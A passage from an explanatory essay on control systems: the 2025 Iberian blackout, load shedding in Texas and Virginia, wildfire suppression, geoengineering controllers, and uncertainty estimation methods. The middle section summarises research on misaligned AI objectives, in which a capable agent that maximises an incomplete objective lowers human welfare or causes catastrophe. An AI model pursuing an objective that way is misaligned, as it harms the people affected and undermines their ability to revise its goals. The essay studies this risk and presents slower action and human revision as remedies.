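Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that each plant absorbed reactive power as a fixed fraction of the power it generated, regardless of voltage. If the fraction is 0.2, a plant generating 300 megawatts absorbs 60 megavars, the unit for reactive power, and only 20 if its output drops to 100 megawatts. A plant that controlled voltage would absorb more as the voltage rose.

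Fixed power factor works well enough if output changes slowly and other equipment controls the voltage. After 12:32, neither condition held. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) works through the figures in the ENTSO-E report. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in 48 seconds. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs 0.203 megavars for each megawatt it generates, so the plants stopped absorbing about 100 megavars just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Several large conventional plants that were required to control the voltage also absorbed less than they should have.

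The disconnections then followed quickly.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, with the loss of 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces trip, with the loss of 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
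| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

Relays had tripped these plants to protect equipment from high voltage. Disconnecting a plant makes sense for its owner, and most grids can do without it. But the plants connected through the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. After they disconnected, the voltage on the main grid there rose from below 418 to 424 kilovolts. Each later disconnection further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then tripped too. Unlike the late corrections in the previous section, which grew into swings, this loop only pushed the voltage up.

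When the transformer tripped, the voltage on the main grid near Granada was still under 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe. The relay had responded to the voltage on the other side of the transformer. Red Eléctrica infers that, after the swings, the transformer was still set to boost a low voltage and its adjustable ratio changed too slowly. This is plausible, but some plant owners had no recordings of their own trips. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not establish why those units disconnected, and that the exact order of many events is uncertain.

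Spain's rules also left little margin between the highest voltage allowed in normal operation and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The main grid could reach 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found some relays set to trip below even those limits, and some that tripped immediately when a short delay would have let a brief voltage peak pass.

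### What load shedding did to the voltage

The loss of generation made the frequency fall, so automatic defences began to disconnect customers. Red Eléctrica reports that relays cut off about 2,000 megawatts of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants when the frequency reached 49.5 hertz, and another 588 megawatts at 49.3. Disconnection of industrial customers and households began at 49 hertz. The panel confirmed that the defences in both countries worked as designed.

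Engineers designed automatic load shedding for a grid that is short of generation and has no serious voltage problem. Disconnecting customers slows the fall in frequency, but it also leaves the lines more lightly loaded and removes motors and other equipment that absorb reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage, which was already too high on 28 April.

The sources differ on how firmly they blame load shedding for raising the voltage further. Red Eléctrica says that it did, and that it spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country. Spain's energy ministry was more cautious, saying that load shedding "may have even contributed" to the surge, according to PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain’s April blackout*. Albustami and Taha, drawing on the ENTSO-E report, list the disconnection of pumps and customers among the causes of the voltage rise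 in the final minute. ENTSO-E's briefing says only that load shedding could not stop the blackout "due to its overvoltage nature".

Given the physics, load shedding very likely raised the voltage somewhat further, but it probably hastened a collapse that was already under way. By the time the first pumps disconnected, the grid had lost over 2,000 megawatts of generation and Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with France. Plants were still tripping in the same few seconds, so it is hard to separate their effect on the voltage from the effect of disconnecting customers.

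It is also uncertain how much consumption the scheme removed. In a press release, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that load shedding had worked correctly on the transmission grid but that it lacked the information to assess shedding on the local networks. Those networks had rooftop solar and the day was sunny, so some of their circuits may have been supplying power when the relays cut them off, as in South Australia. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended the same remedy, blocking the relays of circuits that are exporting power.

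Another automatic control made the shortage worse. The direct-current link to France was in constant-power mode, one of the measures against the swings, so it kept sending 1,000 megawatts out of Spain while relays were disconnecting Spanish customers. It stopped only in the final moments. A link that responded to the frequency could have reduced or reversed its exports, but Red Eléctrica says the French operator had declined that function at the design stage.

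More inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism, according to the panel's simulations, but faster voltage control might have. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual switching was too slow for the last 38 seconds, and that only equipment able to adjust its reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage rise.

### Who could have seen it coming in Spain

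Red Eléctrica says that at noon nothing suggested what was about to happen. This is fair for the swings, which began a few minutes later, but less convincing for the voltage. By its own account, the voltage rose by about 30 kilovolts at some substations between 11:04 and 11:09, and transformers supplying the railway tripped although the main grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to what may have happened later at other substations.

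Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, report rapid, uncontrolled voltage changes on the morning of the blackout and in the week before it. The combination of falling frequency and rising voltage had occurred before, in 2021, when the Iberian grid separated from France but survived. According to Power Magazine, about 1,000 megawatts of Spanish generation tripped because of overvoltage, while relays disconnected pumps, industrial customers and 3,600 megawatts of other consumption. Operators had switched reactors out then, too, because the voltage had at first been too low.

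The operator had already identified the weakness in its rules. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, says that the operator was waiting for regulators to approve a requirement for renewable plants to control voltage. The plants were technically able to do this, but their owners had not set them up for it because it was not required.

The grid operator and the owners of conventional plants blame each other for much of the rest. Red Eléctrica emphasises that conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power they were obliged to. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by an American research institute, emphasises weaknesses in how Spain controlled its voltage. It notes that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest of 2025, and that operators carried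 out more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities that own power plants, paid for EPRI's work. The ENTSO-E panel's account is the best guide, because experts from two unaffected operators led the panel and it found fault on both sides.

Even the official definitions were written for voltage problems that develop slowly. gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the panel's report, shows that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The European scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it did not count the overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

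A tool that monitored the right voltages could have given some warning. Albustami and Taha developed a method that calculates whether a possible event, such as the loss of one plant, would push the voltage at any relay past its threshold before the available controls could respond. They tested it on four standard test grids and on a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, where they reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The method flagged every event that led to further trips within the relays' response time, and no plant it classified as safe then tripped. These are the designers' own simulations, and the method requires the relays' settings. It can flag plants whose data are missing, but in Spain, where many settings differed from the rules, that list might have been long.

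### Texas gas and Virginia's data centres

The assumption that a circuit only consumes power can also fail without any solar panels. In February 2021 a severe cold spell left Texas short of power, and the grid operator ordered utilities to disconnect customers. People gave that order, but it relied on the same assumption as automatic load shedding, that cutting off a circuit reduces demand without affecting supply. Some of the circuits served gas wells, compressors and processing plants that needed electricity to deliver fuel to gas-fired power stations, so disconnecting them reduced the stations' gas supply during the shortage.

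Frozen equipment at wells and power stations contributed more to the shortage than the power cuts did, but the cuts made it worse. Utilities kept lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, that they would not disconnect, but many gas sites were not on them. The gas companies knew which of their sites ran on grid power, and the utilities knew which circuits they would cut first. Federal investigators had also described power cuts to gas facilities during a Texas cold spell in 2011.

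On 10 July 2024, customers' protective equipment left the grid in Virginia with too much power. A high-voltage line developed a fault, and automatic switches tried several times to reconnect it, each time causing another brief dip in voltage. Data centres in the area had equipment that moves them onto their own batteries and generators when the supply is poor. Some of this equipment counted the dips and, after several in quick succession, disconnected the data centres from the grid and kept them off it. About 1,500 megawatts of consumption disappeared almost at once, and voltage and frequency rose.

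Grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had not expected one faulty line to cause the loss of that much demand. They could assume that customers would stay connected through a short fault when each customer was small and had different equipment. That assumption failed when many large data centres in one area had similar protective settings, much as the forecast based on average use in the previous section failed when heaters were synchronised. The data centre operators knew how their equipment would respond to repeated dips, but the grid operators' models did not include those settings.

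## Side effects of narrow objectives in ecosystems and simulated climate control

The relays that disconnected Spanish customers in April 2025 were set to respond only to frequency, but they probably also raised the voltage as a side effect. Better predictions alone don't prevent side effects, because a controller can predict a side effect perfectly and still cause it if the effect doesn't change the controller's score.

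### Why designers miss side effects

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that a system causes besides the intended ones when it operates in the open world. Its examples involve much smaller systems than a grid. In one, a self-driving car that minimises travel time drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, because its objective doesn't penalise splashing them.

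A side effect can also occur when the objective is sound. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the road and wouldn't move. The passengers didn't want to hit the birds either, but the cars' model didn't include the fact that a car can edge forward and startle a gull into leaving. Developers later added it. Unlike the splashing car, which needs a different objective, these cars only needed more knowledge.

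Designers rarely have this information in advance. Some side effects are hard to imagine before they happen, and others appear only in conditions that differ from the tests. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. The examples here apply them to a dam.

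| Property | Question | Example at a dam |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is it? | A muddy footpath, or a drowned camper |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo it? | A dried-out marsh may recover, but an extinct fish will not |
| Avoidability | Could the controller do its job without it? | Catching a flood always keeps silt from the fields downstream |
| Frequency | Is it common or rare? | Erosion after every large release, or only after the largest |
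| Stochasticity | Does it always follow the action? | A sudden cut in flow strands fish only if some are in the shallows |
| Observability | Can the controller detect it? | The only gauge measures the lake's level, not the river's temperature |
| Exclusivity | Does it stop the controller from doing its job? | Silt may eventually fill the lake, but dead fish don't affect the water supply |

Whether a side effect interferes with the system's assigned task matters most for finding it early. If silt reduces the lake's capacity, the operators will notice because the town's supply suffers, but they may never notice the loss of fish. Saisubramanian and colleagues also expect many side effects to be moderately severe, doing real damage but not enough to make anyone withdraw the system. Designers usually test for catastrophes, so these side effects get less attention.

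### When a rising score lowers welfare

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a machine whose objective counts only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Limited resources force trade-offs between these attributes. They proved that, under certain conditions, pursuing any such objective eventually makes people worse off. Fixing side effects one at a time may therefore not prevent harm if the objective still leaves out something people value.

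Suppose a dam diverts water from a river to a town. Let T be the yearly value of that water to the town and R the yearly value of the river to everyone downstream, both in millions of dollars. The first diversions hardly affect the river, but each further one does more damage than the last:

R = 10 − T²/10

People care about T + R, but the controller's objective counts only T.

| T, the controller's score | R, the river | T + R, total welfare |
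|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |

R is negative when the river causes a net loss, for example because seawater moves up the empty channel and spoils wells. Until T reaches 5, the controller's score and total welfare rise together, so a trial that ended there would look like a complete success. Beyond that point, each extra million for the town costs the people downstream more than a million, but the controller's score keeps rising.

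The theorem requires that any large enough change to the world be either impossible or bad for people overall, and that at least one uncounted attribute be able to fall far enough. If the river's value could not drop below 0, the controller in the example would have to stop at T = 10, where people are no worse off than at the start. When both conditions hold, the result does not depend on how the machine searches for its actions.

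Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that people can benefit from an incomplete objective if they revise it often enough. Suppose the dam's controller raises T by 1 each month. If people compare the town's gains with the river's losses every three months, they will stop the controller at month 6, when total welfare is 12.4, almost the maximum. If they check only once a year, T will have reached 12 by the first check and welfare will have fallen to 7.6, lower than before the dam diverted any water.

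This remedy requires the machine to change the world slowly compared with how fast people can react, to avoid wasting resources, and to leave people able to change its objective. In practice, the hardest requirement may be measuring R in time. A town can read its water meter every day, but the decline of a river or forest may take decades to become obvious.

A more capable machine needs a more complete objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions. Under their conditions, an agent that acts at random is useless but fairly harmless, while a highly capable agent that maximises an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe. Making the objective safe would take more information about what people want than is practical to collect. Limiting the agent's capabilities by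 the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

One example is an AI agent that maintains the software a utility uses to run its grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as well as before. If it makes random changes, it probably won't even write code that the utility accepts, so causing serious harm takes skill.

In this theory the agent knows how its environment works, so the objective alone causes the harm, unlike in the model exploitation described earlier. The theory also assumes that pursuing an arbitrary objective with great skill would leave the world almost worthless. That is plausible for an agent that can rearrange most of the world, but much less so for a dam controller that can only choose to release between 0 and 10 units of water a day. The theory becomes more relevant to such controllers as their operators give them more kinds of action.

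### Steady output from a weaker ecosystem

Agencies used rules with narrow objectives to manage forests, rivers and fisheries long before anyone considered automating the job. Their record provides evidence from real systems, though not about learned controllers.

*Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) gives the best-known account of what goes wrong when an ecosystem is managed for a single output. *The Pathology of Command and Control* (Cox, 2016) later combined this account with two related theories and set out the steps. An agency picks one output, such as timber, and treats the ecosystem as simple and predictable. It then suppresses the natural variation that interferes with the output. This works at first, but the variation also sustained parts of the ecosystem that the agency doesn't measure. As those parts decline, the ecosystem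 becomes less able to recover from a shock.

When control succeeds in keeping output steady, the problem becomes harder to fix. Industries invest because of the steady output, come to depend on it, and press for more control when trouble starts. The agency then treats each new symptom without addressing the cause. Cox calls this stage lock-in.

German foresters replaced mixed woodland with a single species of conifer to produce more timber, and the hollow trees where woodpeckers and owls had nested disappeared. The foresters then put up nesting boxes, raised ant colonies that schoolchildren tended, and brought back several species of spider. According to the political scientist James Scott, whom Cox quotes, these efforts had mixed success because the foresters were trying to restore the forest's functions without restoring its diversity.

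Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" of resource management is to keep the important kinds and ranges of natural variation. Engineers, by contrast, usually consider a controller better when the quantity it controls varies less.

### Putting out every fire

Wildfire policy in the United States is an example of how a narrow objective can cause side effects. In 1935 the Forest Service adopted its "10 a.m. policy", which required crews to put out every new fire by the morning after it was reported. The objective was simple and easy to check. According to Colorado Politics' *Firefighters’ deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026), the service kept the policy until 1978. By then it had become too expensive, and decades without fire had left forest floors thick with dead wood and undergrowth, which made later fires hotter and faster.

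Hessburg et al. (2021) write that land management decisions led to an abrupt and lasting fall in fire frequency in many western North American forests, beginning more than 170 years ago. Fuel then built up and became more continuous, which makes fires more severe. Hessburg et al. also strongly link the growth in burned area to a warming climate, so firefighting explains only part of what has happened since.

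Firefighting makes the remaining fires more severe on average in two ways. Over years, it lets fuel build up. It also has an immediate effect, because crews can stop mild fires but not extreme ones, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme. Suppose a region has 90 mild fires a year that each burn 10 hectares, one of them severely, and 10 extreme fires that each burn 100 hectares, 60 of them severely. Without firefighting, 1,900 hectares burn, 36% of them severely. If crews stop every mild fire but no extreme ones, 1,000 hectares burn, 60% of them severely.

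Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this second effect the suppression bias in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. They measured it by simulating the same fires, with the same weather and fuel, under five policies. One policy left all fires alone. Three fought fires at different levels of effort and, like real crews, had the most success against mild ones. The fifth, a "progressive" policy, let mild fires burn and focused on stopping more intense ones.

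Under the strongest of the ordinary policies, the share of each fire that burned severely was more than double what it was without firefighting. Average severity rose by as much as it would have after 102 years of drying from climate change. As the simulated climate dried, the area burned each year doubled every 14 years under this policy, compared with every 39 years without firefighting and every 44 years under the progressive policy.

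The doubling times can be misleading because the burned area under the strongest ordinary policy grew quickly from a much lower starting point. Less land still burned in total under that policy than with no firefighting. In the invented region above, the severely burned area also falls slightly, from 690 to 600 hectares. The suppression bias therefore doesn't show that firefighting increases total damage, but the bias does remove the mild fires that clear fuel and that many plants and animals depend on.

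Kreider and colleagues left out the build-up of fuel, which is the main factor in whether firefighting increases total damage in the long run. No fire in their model affects a later one, so the simulation probably underestimates the long-term effect. The simulation does closely match the real concentration of burned area in the largest fires. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area under the strongest ordinary policy, compared with 98% in the United States.

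*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports that in simulated Mediterranean landscapes, strong, active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89%, with little difference between climate scenarios. It also reduced the share of the burned area due to large fires. How well suppression works probably depends on the landscape and on how many crews are available, so a less favourable finding from dry American conifer forests may not apply elsewhere.

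Firefighting can also reinforce itself through public opinion. When crews stop all the mild fires, most people see only the extreme ones, and Kreider and colleagues expect this to make the public less willing to let any fire burn. Betancourt's article *America is losing its war against wildfire* (2026) describes American firefighting as stuck in a "doom loop".

In April 2026, after a hot, dry winter, the US agriculture and interior secretaries told their agencies to use a "full suppression" strategy. AP's *Full suppression* (2026) calls this a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire to manage wild land. Supporters argue that quick action stops small fires from becoming disasters, and that a fire left to burn fills the air with smoke and may escape. Their argument is strong in a single dry summer, when the fuel is already there and an escaped fire could destroy a town.

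The argument against full suppression concerns later summers and the risk to crews. In June, fire overran a crew sent to fight what were then small fires in a remote part of Colorado, and four firefighters died. The Daily World's *Wildfire veterans fear federal tactics, extreme fires could put crews at risk* (2026) quotes a retired Forest Service official who sees the new directions as a return to the 10 a.m. policy and calls full suppression "a promise that can’t be kept". The directions mention safety, and the interior secretary told his staff to weigh the probability of success. The dispute is about how much these qualifications affect decisions in the field when the stated goal is to stop every fire early.

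### Objections to the pathology argument

A narrow objective can also protect things it leaves out. Cox gives the example of the US Endangered Species Act, under which land is often managed for one species in the hope of preserving the rest of its habitat. If the dam controller's objective were the number of trout in the river, it would have to keep the water cool, clean and flowing, which would benefit many other species. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the attributes included in the objective compete with those left out. Ecologists still disagree about how well managing for a single species works.

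Some control and simplification are unavoidable. Holling and Meffe themselves accept that control over nature has brought people great benefits, and nobody can measure everything in a forest. Cox concludes that the useful question is how much control to use and what kind.

The problem extends beyond central governments. Cox cites irrigators in Colorado's San Luis Valley and a fishing community in the Dominican Republic as evidence that local groups also choose technical fixes for symptoms. Companies that want steady timber yields simplify forests much as governments do.

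The evidence for the general theory is still fairly thin. Cox wrote his version because the original works were too informal to test reliably, but he did not test it himself. The theory's famous cases, like the motorway that worsened congestion, are a biased sample. Lock-in can also end, as it did when the Forest Service abandoned the 10 a.m. policy after more than forty years.

### A controller for the Earth's temperature

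Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting slightly more sunlight. The most studied method is to release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze of tiny droplets, or aerosols. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 did this naturally and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Nobody has done it deliberately on a scale that would affect the climate, so the evidence about controlling geoengineering comes from simulation.

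Ben Kravitz, Douglas MacMartin and colleagues designed a feedback controller that holds three measures of surface temperature at target values: the global average, the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. The second measure matters largely because the tropical rain belt shifts towards the warmer hemisphere if one cools more than the other, which could bring drought to regions such as the Sahel.

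The controller can release sulphur dioxide at 15 and 30 degrees north and south. The aerosols mostly spread towards the pole of the hemisphere where they are released, so the choice of latitude affects where the cooling occurs. Once a year, the controller compares the three measures with their targets. It starts from a forecast of how much aerosol the year's greenhouse gases will require, then corrects that amount using the latest errors and the errors accumulated since the start. It then converts the result into a release rate for each latitude.

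Responding to accumulated errors lets the controller succeed with a poor model. Suppose the aerosols must offset 1°C of warming, and each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide released per year cools the planet by 0.1°C, but the model overestimates this cooling as 0.125°C. The controller releases 8 million tonnes a year, and the planet stays 0.2°C too warm. If the controller then raises the yearly release by 5 million tonnes for each degree of remaining error, it adds 1 million tonnes the next year, and the error drops to 0.1°C. The error then halves every year, although nobody has corrected the model.

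However, by the stability rule for late corrections, the same setting would fail if the aerosols were more than four times as strong as in the example, or only twice as strong if the temperature readings arrived a year late. The oceans' slow response would lower these limits further.

In 2014 Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues designed a control strategy in one climate model and tested it in another, which stood in for the real world. Adjusting releases each year using feedback came much closer to the temperature goal than a release schedule fixed in advance, especially when the designers had misjudged how strongly the planet would respond. This is better evidence than a test in the model used for the design, though two climate models can share mistakes.

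### What the climate controller left uncontrolled

Two large sets of simulations have used the controller with the three temperature targets. The Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS) assumed very high greenhouse gas emissions, and its controller was set to keep temperatures at their 2020 levels until the end of the century. ARISE assumed moderate emissions, started the releases in 2035 and had a target of 1.5°C of global warming. In both, the controller kept the three measures close to their targets. In GLENS this eventually required about 50 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly as much as three Pinatubo eruptions.

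Other parts of the climate still changed when temperature was held steady. Sunlight drives much of the world's evaporation, and greenhouse gases affect rainfall in ways that dimming the sun doesn't cancel. If aerosols offset all the warming, global rainfall ends up slightly lower than before. The aerosols also absorb heat and warm the stratosphere, which changes winds far below. In GLENS, northern Eurasia had milder winters than in the target climate, and India's monsoon weakened. The oceans continued to acidify because the carbon dioxide was still in the air.

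Supporters compare these results with a world that has the same emissions and no aerosols. Simulations find that, compared with that world, most regions would be closer to their earlier climate in both temperature and rainfall. Critics can accept this and still object that a good average does not help a region whose monsoon has weakened, or settle who should choose the targets. Adding rainfall to the objective would not fully solve the problem, because a controller with four release rates cannot hold rainfall steady in dozens of countries at once. Any set of targets therefore neglects some regions' interests.

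The results also depend on the climate model. GLENS and ARISE used successive versions of the same American model, but the controller released more of the sulphur dioxide in the northern hemisphere in GLENS and most of it in the southern hemisphere in ARISE. When researchers ran the ARISE strategy in a British model, the Arctic still warmed considerably, although the strategy had met its targets in the American model. Feedback can correct the amount of cooling, but the four release points limit the patterns of cooling it can produce.

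Some critics oppose solar geoengineering however well the controller works. In 2022 more than 60 academics called for an international agreement not to use it, arguing that it could not be governed fairly and that the prospect of it could weaken efforts to cut emissions. The simulations can't test the second concern, because the researchers fix the emissions in advance. If governments emitted more because temperatures were steady, the controller would have to release more aerosol every year. Supporters reply that the current path is also dangerous, and that governments need research to compare the risks.

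### What happens if the releases stop

Aerosols fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the releases stopped suddenly, the warming they had been offsetting would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. In simulations, a large part of it typically returns within about a decade. If aerosols were offsetting 1.5°C of warming and two-thirds of it returned in ten years, the planet would warm by 1°C in that time, about four times the recent rate. Species and farmers would have much less time to adapt than if the same warming had come gradually.

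As with fuel building up in a forest without fire, the controlled quantity stays steady while the danger grows. Carbon dioxide is easier to track than dead wood because instruments measure it continuously and the controller's rising release rate shows roughly how much warming it is offsetting. Operators would therefore know the size of the danger, but they could not remove it quickly.

An operator could in principle avoid the shock by reducing the releases gradually over several decades, so that the warming returned slowly, or by using aerosols to offset only a small part of the warming. Some researchers think a sudden and lasting stop is unlikely, because the haze takes months to clear and another country with suitable aircraft could resume the releases in that time. Critics doubt that countries would cooperate well enough during a war or an economic collapse, the events most likely to stop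 the releases.

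## Estimating how far a model can be trusted

The aerosol strategy that met its temperature targets in an American climate model let the Arctic warm considerably in a British one. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so the size of the disagreement is a rough sign of how far to trust either. Several methods turn this kind of evidence into a number that a controller can use.

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions, so that an operator can tell which of two plans is more likely to go wrong, or it can give the size of the likely error, such as an inflow of 12, give or take 3. An estimate of size is calibrated if it holds as often as it should. For example, 90% intervals should contain the outcome on about 90 days in 100. An estimate can rank predictions well and still be badly calibrated.

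Most tests of these methods use simulated robots and vehicles or past market data. None of the tests described here involved a controller running a real grid or dam.

The hillside described earlier can illustrate how each method works and fails. It sheds 40% of the first 50 millimetres of rain in a storm and 90% of the rest. The records contain no storm above 50 millimetres, but the next one will bring 150 millimetres and produce 110 millimetres of runoff.

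### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models, often five, trained on the same records. Each starts from different random settings or learns from a different random sample of the data. For a proposed action, every member makes a prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the usual calculation for M members:

mean = (1/M) × sum of the predictions

disagreement = (1/M) × sum of (prediction − mean)²

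Suppose five models predict runoff of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 millimetres. Their mean is 60 millimetres and their standard deviation is 1.4 millimetres. If the actual runoff is 110 millimetres, the error is about 35 times the standard deviation.

The five models agree because each assumes that the hillside always sheds the same share of the rain. Neural networks are more flexible and can fit the same records yet extrapolate differently, so their predictions often differ more where data are missing. But models with the same design and data tend to miss the same things. Five versions of the 1996 grid model with slightly different settings, for example, would all have left out automatic generation control.

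### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses past measurements and two assumptions to predict a quantity at every point and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The first assumption is a distance, ℓ, beyond which a measurement at one point is little help in predicting the value at another. The second is the quantity's typical size, s.

Suppose the designers use one to describe the errors of the 40% rule. They set s at 10 millimetres of runoff and ℓ at 50 millimetres of rain. With a single exact measurement, the uncertainty at a distance d from it is:

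uncertainty = s × √(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

If that measurement is a 50-millimetre storm for which the rule was exactly right, the uncertainty is 4.7 for a storm of 75 millimetres, 8.0 for 100 and 9.9 for 150. This is much better than the ensemble's 1.4, because the uncertainty grows with distance from the data whether or not any models disagree. Each additional measurement reduces the uncertainty near it. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the data takes eight times as much.

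The real error at 150 millimetres is 50, five times the stated uncertainty. The typical error size of 10 may have suited small storms, but errors are much larger once the soil is soaked. Designers often fit s and ℓ to the data. Here every recorded error is close to zero, so the fitted s would be tiny and the warning would almost disappear.

A Gaussian process can be overconfident about a sudden jump. If a relay disconnects a plant at some voltage, and the records include measurements just below and just above that voltage, the model will usually fit a smooth curve between them with little predicted uncertainty.

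### Weighing rival models

Bayesian model weighting starts from a list of candidate models, each with a weight that expresses how plausible it seems. After each measurement, the method multiplies every weight by the probability its model gave to that measurement, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted mixture of the candidates' predictions.

Suppose the hillside sheds 40% of the rain under rule A and 45% under rule B, and each rule starts with a weight of 50%. A 50-millimetre storm produces 20 millimetres of runoff, measured with a standard error of 2 millimetres. Rule A predicted 20 and rule B 22.5, so the measurement was 0.46 times as likely under B as under A, and B's weight falls to 31%. After ten storms with the same result, B's weight is 0.04%, and the method relies almost entirely on rule A, which predicts 60 millimetres of runoff for the coming storm.

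The weights only compare the candidate models with each other. If the true model isn't among them, the method usually becomes more and more certain of the least bad one. In Boettiger's fishery, a single update moved almost all the belief to the model that led to worse decisions.

The method works much better when the list includes the correct rule. Suppose the designers add rule C, which is correct and accounts for soaked soil. A and C make the same prediction for every storm up to 50 millimetres, so records of those storms cannot change their relative weights. If the two rules started with equal weights, the forecast for a 150-millimetre storm gives even chances to 60 and 110, which fairly reflects what the records can show. But if the designers thought C far-fetched and gave it a hundredth of A's weight, that ratio stays the same until the first large storm.

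### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the hillside behaves. It works with any model and uses a list of the model's past errors on data that the designers didn't use to fit it. With 99 past errors and a target of 90%, the method sorts the errors by size and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of the new prediction. If that error is 3 millimetres and the model predicts 60 for the coming storm, the interval is 57 to 63 millimetres.

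If the new error is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give the general rule:

position in the ranking = (number of past errors + 1) × target coverage, rounded up

The number of past errors limits the confidence level the method can guarantee. A 99% interval requires at least 99 past errors, and a 99.99% interval requires at least 9,999, which would take more than 27 years of daily forecasts to collect.

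The guarantee also holds only on average over all days. If one day in ten is stormy, a 90% interval for a dam's inflow could be wrong on every stormy day and still meet the guarantee by being right on all the others.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new errors wouldn't change their joint probability. The 150-millimetre storm breaks this condition because the record contains nothing like it, so an interval of 57 to 63 millimetres misses the real runoff by 47 millimetres.

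### Repairs for changing conditions

On records of Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target over a substantial stretch of time. Their repair gives less weight to older errors, and it kept coverage at about 90%. They also proved a limit on the damage:

lost coverage ≤ sum of (weight × distance) / (1 + sum of weights)

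The distance for each old data point is 0 if swapping it with the new one would make no detectable difference, and at most 1.

Suppose a wildfire strips the hillside after the first 49 of 99 recorded storms. If all storms have equal weight and each storm before the fire has a distance of 1, coverage could fall by up to 49 points, so the 90% interval might cover only 41% of outcomes. If each storm counts 5% less than the one after it, coverage falls by at most 6.8 points. If each counts 10% less, the weights add up to the equivalent of just under nine past errors, which is too few for a 90% interval, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. No weighting helps for the first storm after the fire, because every old error has a distance of 1.

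Another repair adjusts the target as misses occur. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α, here 10%, with a working rate that changes at every step:

new working rate = old working rate + γ × (α − miss)

The miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With their γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises the rate by 0.0005.

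The researchers compared the adaptive method with the fixed one on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive method performed well on all 12. The fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90% on four stocks, which the researchers chose because it clearly failed on them. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which the fixed intervals failed during the 2008 financial crisis.

The proof for the adaptive method makes no assumption about how the data change, but it guarantees only the long-run miss rate. With these settings, the average miss rate over T steps is within 181/T of the target. That is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 steps, or about 14 months of hourly forecasts. Starting from a working rate of 10%, the intervals could miss 23 times in a row before the method makes them infinitely wide, and a dam may fail after the first few misses. A related method in *Conformal Policy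 Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) adjusts the width of the interval directly, and its guarantee covers every window of time, with a looser bound for shorter windows.

### When the controller causes the change

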